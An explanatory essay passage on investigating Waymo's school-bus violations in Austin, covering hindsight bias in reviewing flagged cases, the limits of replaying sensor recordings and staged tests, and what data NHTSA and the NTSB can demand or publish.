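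People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. In experiments published by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, participants who had been told the outcome of a historical episode rated that outcome as more likely than participants who had not.

Investigators of a monitoring failure are especially likely to make this error when they ask whether earlier flagged cases showed the same pattern. Suppose they search 2,000 flagged cases and find three that resemble the incident. The same queue may have contained 60 other groups of three similar cases that led to nothing, and the reviewers could not have known which group would matter. In hindsight, though, the three cases look like a warning that someone ignored.

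A fairer test is to give the queue, as it stood the day before the incident, to reviewers who don't know what happened next. If they escalate the three cases, the original reviewers probably should have too. If they don't, blaming the original reviewers won't help, and the company should change how it groups and ranks cases.

Waymo only later identified the 22 September event as the first of its kind. At the time it was one slow pass with no collision or citation, and it would be unfair to expect a recall on that evidence. The case for acting grew stronger as the events accumulated. If a city normally had one such event every five weeks, three or more would occur by chance in any given two-week period less than 1% of the time, so a cumulative sum of weekly counts could have raised an alarm at the time. The district's police argue that Waymo knew of the pattern because it had paid each citation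 on time, but the payments prove only that someone at the company received the citations, not that the engineers did.

### The limits of replay

A recording contains only what the sensors measured as the car actually moved. Suppose engineers replay the event of 22 September with the repaired software, and the software now commands the car to stay where it is. The recorded images still come from a car moving at 5 mph, so two seconds later they show the scene from 4.5 m beyond where the car would have been. From then on, the replay tests the software on a situation that its own command would have prevented.

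The replay can therefore show that the repaired car would not have moved off at that moment, but not that it would have kept waiting until the children had crossed. To test that, engineers need a simulator that generates new images for the car's new position and lets other road users react. A driver stuck behind the stationary car might wait, sound the horn or overtake, so the simulator's results depend on how realistic those reactions are.

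Staged tests use real sensors and real buses, but they leave out much of what happens on the road. In early December, Austin's school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. A parking lot has no oncoming traffic, and the test could have uncovered the mistake of 12 January only if a remote worker had taken part under normal working conditions.

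Engineers also cannot learn from replay how many other situations would trigger the same fault. They can change the bus's position, the lighting or the timing of the stop arm in a recorded scene to see how close the repaired software comes to failing, but they test only the variations they think of.

### Who may see the data

The company that built the system usually holds nearly all of the evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows how much a regulator can demand. For each incident, the agency asked Waymo for:

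- the software version, the time and the exact location
- how the company first learned of the incident
- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it
- video of any involvement by remote workers
- a synchronised rendering of the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other road users, and their speeds
- an explanation of the decisions that led to the possible violation

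It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020. The recorder in the earlier example, which stops 15 seconds after the trigger, would not meet the request. A company that fails to respond fully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million.

Waymo could ask NHTSA to treat parts of its answer as confidential business information, but it then also had to supply a redacted version. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the summary of the November query marks both the manufacturer's count of incidents and the total as confidential. Similarly, when Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote workers help their cars, all seven refused to say.

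The NTSB takes a different approach. It has made both Waymo and the school district parties to its investigation, and it intends to publish recommendations that other companies can use. Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which is too late to help decide whether cars should operate near schools next week. The agency also cannot enforce its recommendations.

There are good reasons to restrict the videos, which show children at their bus stops, and the renderings, which may expose how a company's software works. Those reasons don't apply to a monthly table of stopped-bus encounters and violations for each software version. A school district could use that table to check for itself whether a repair had reduced the danger.
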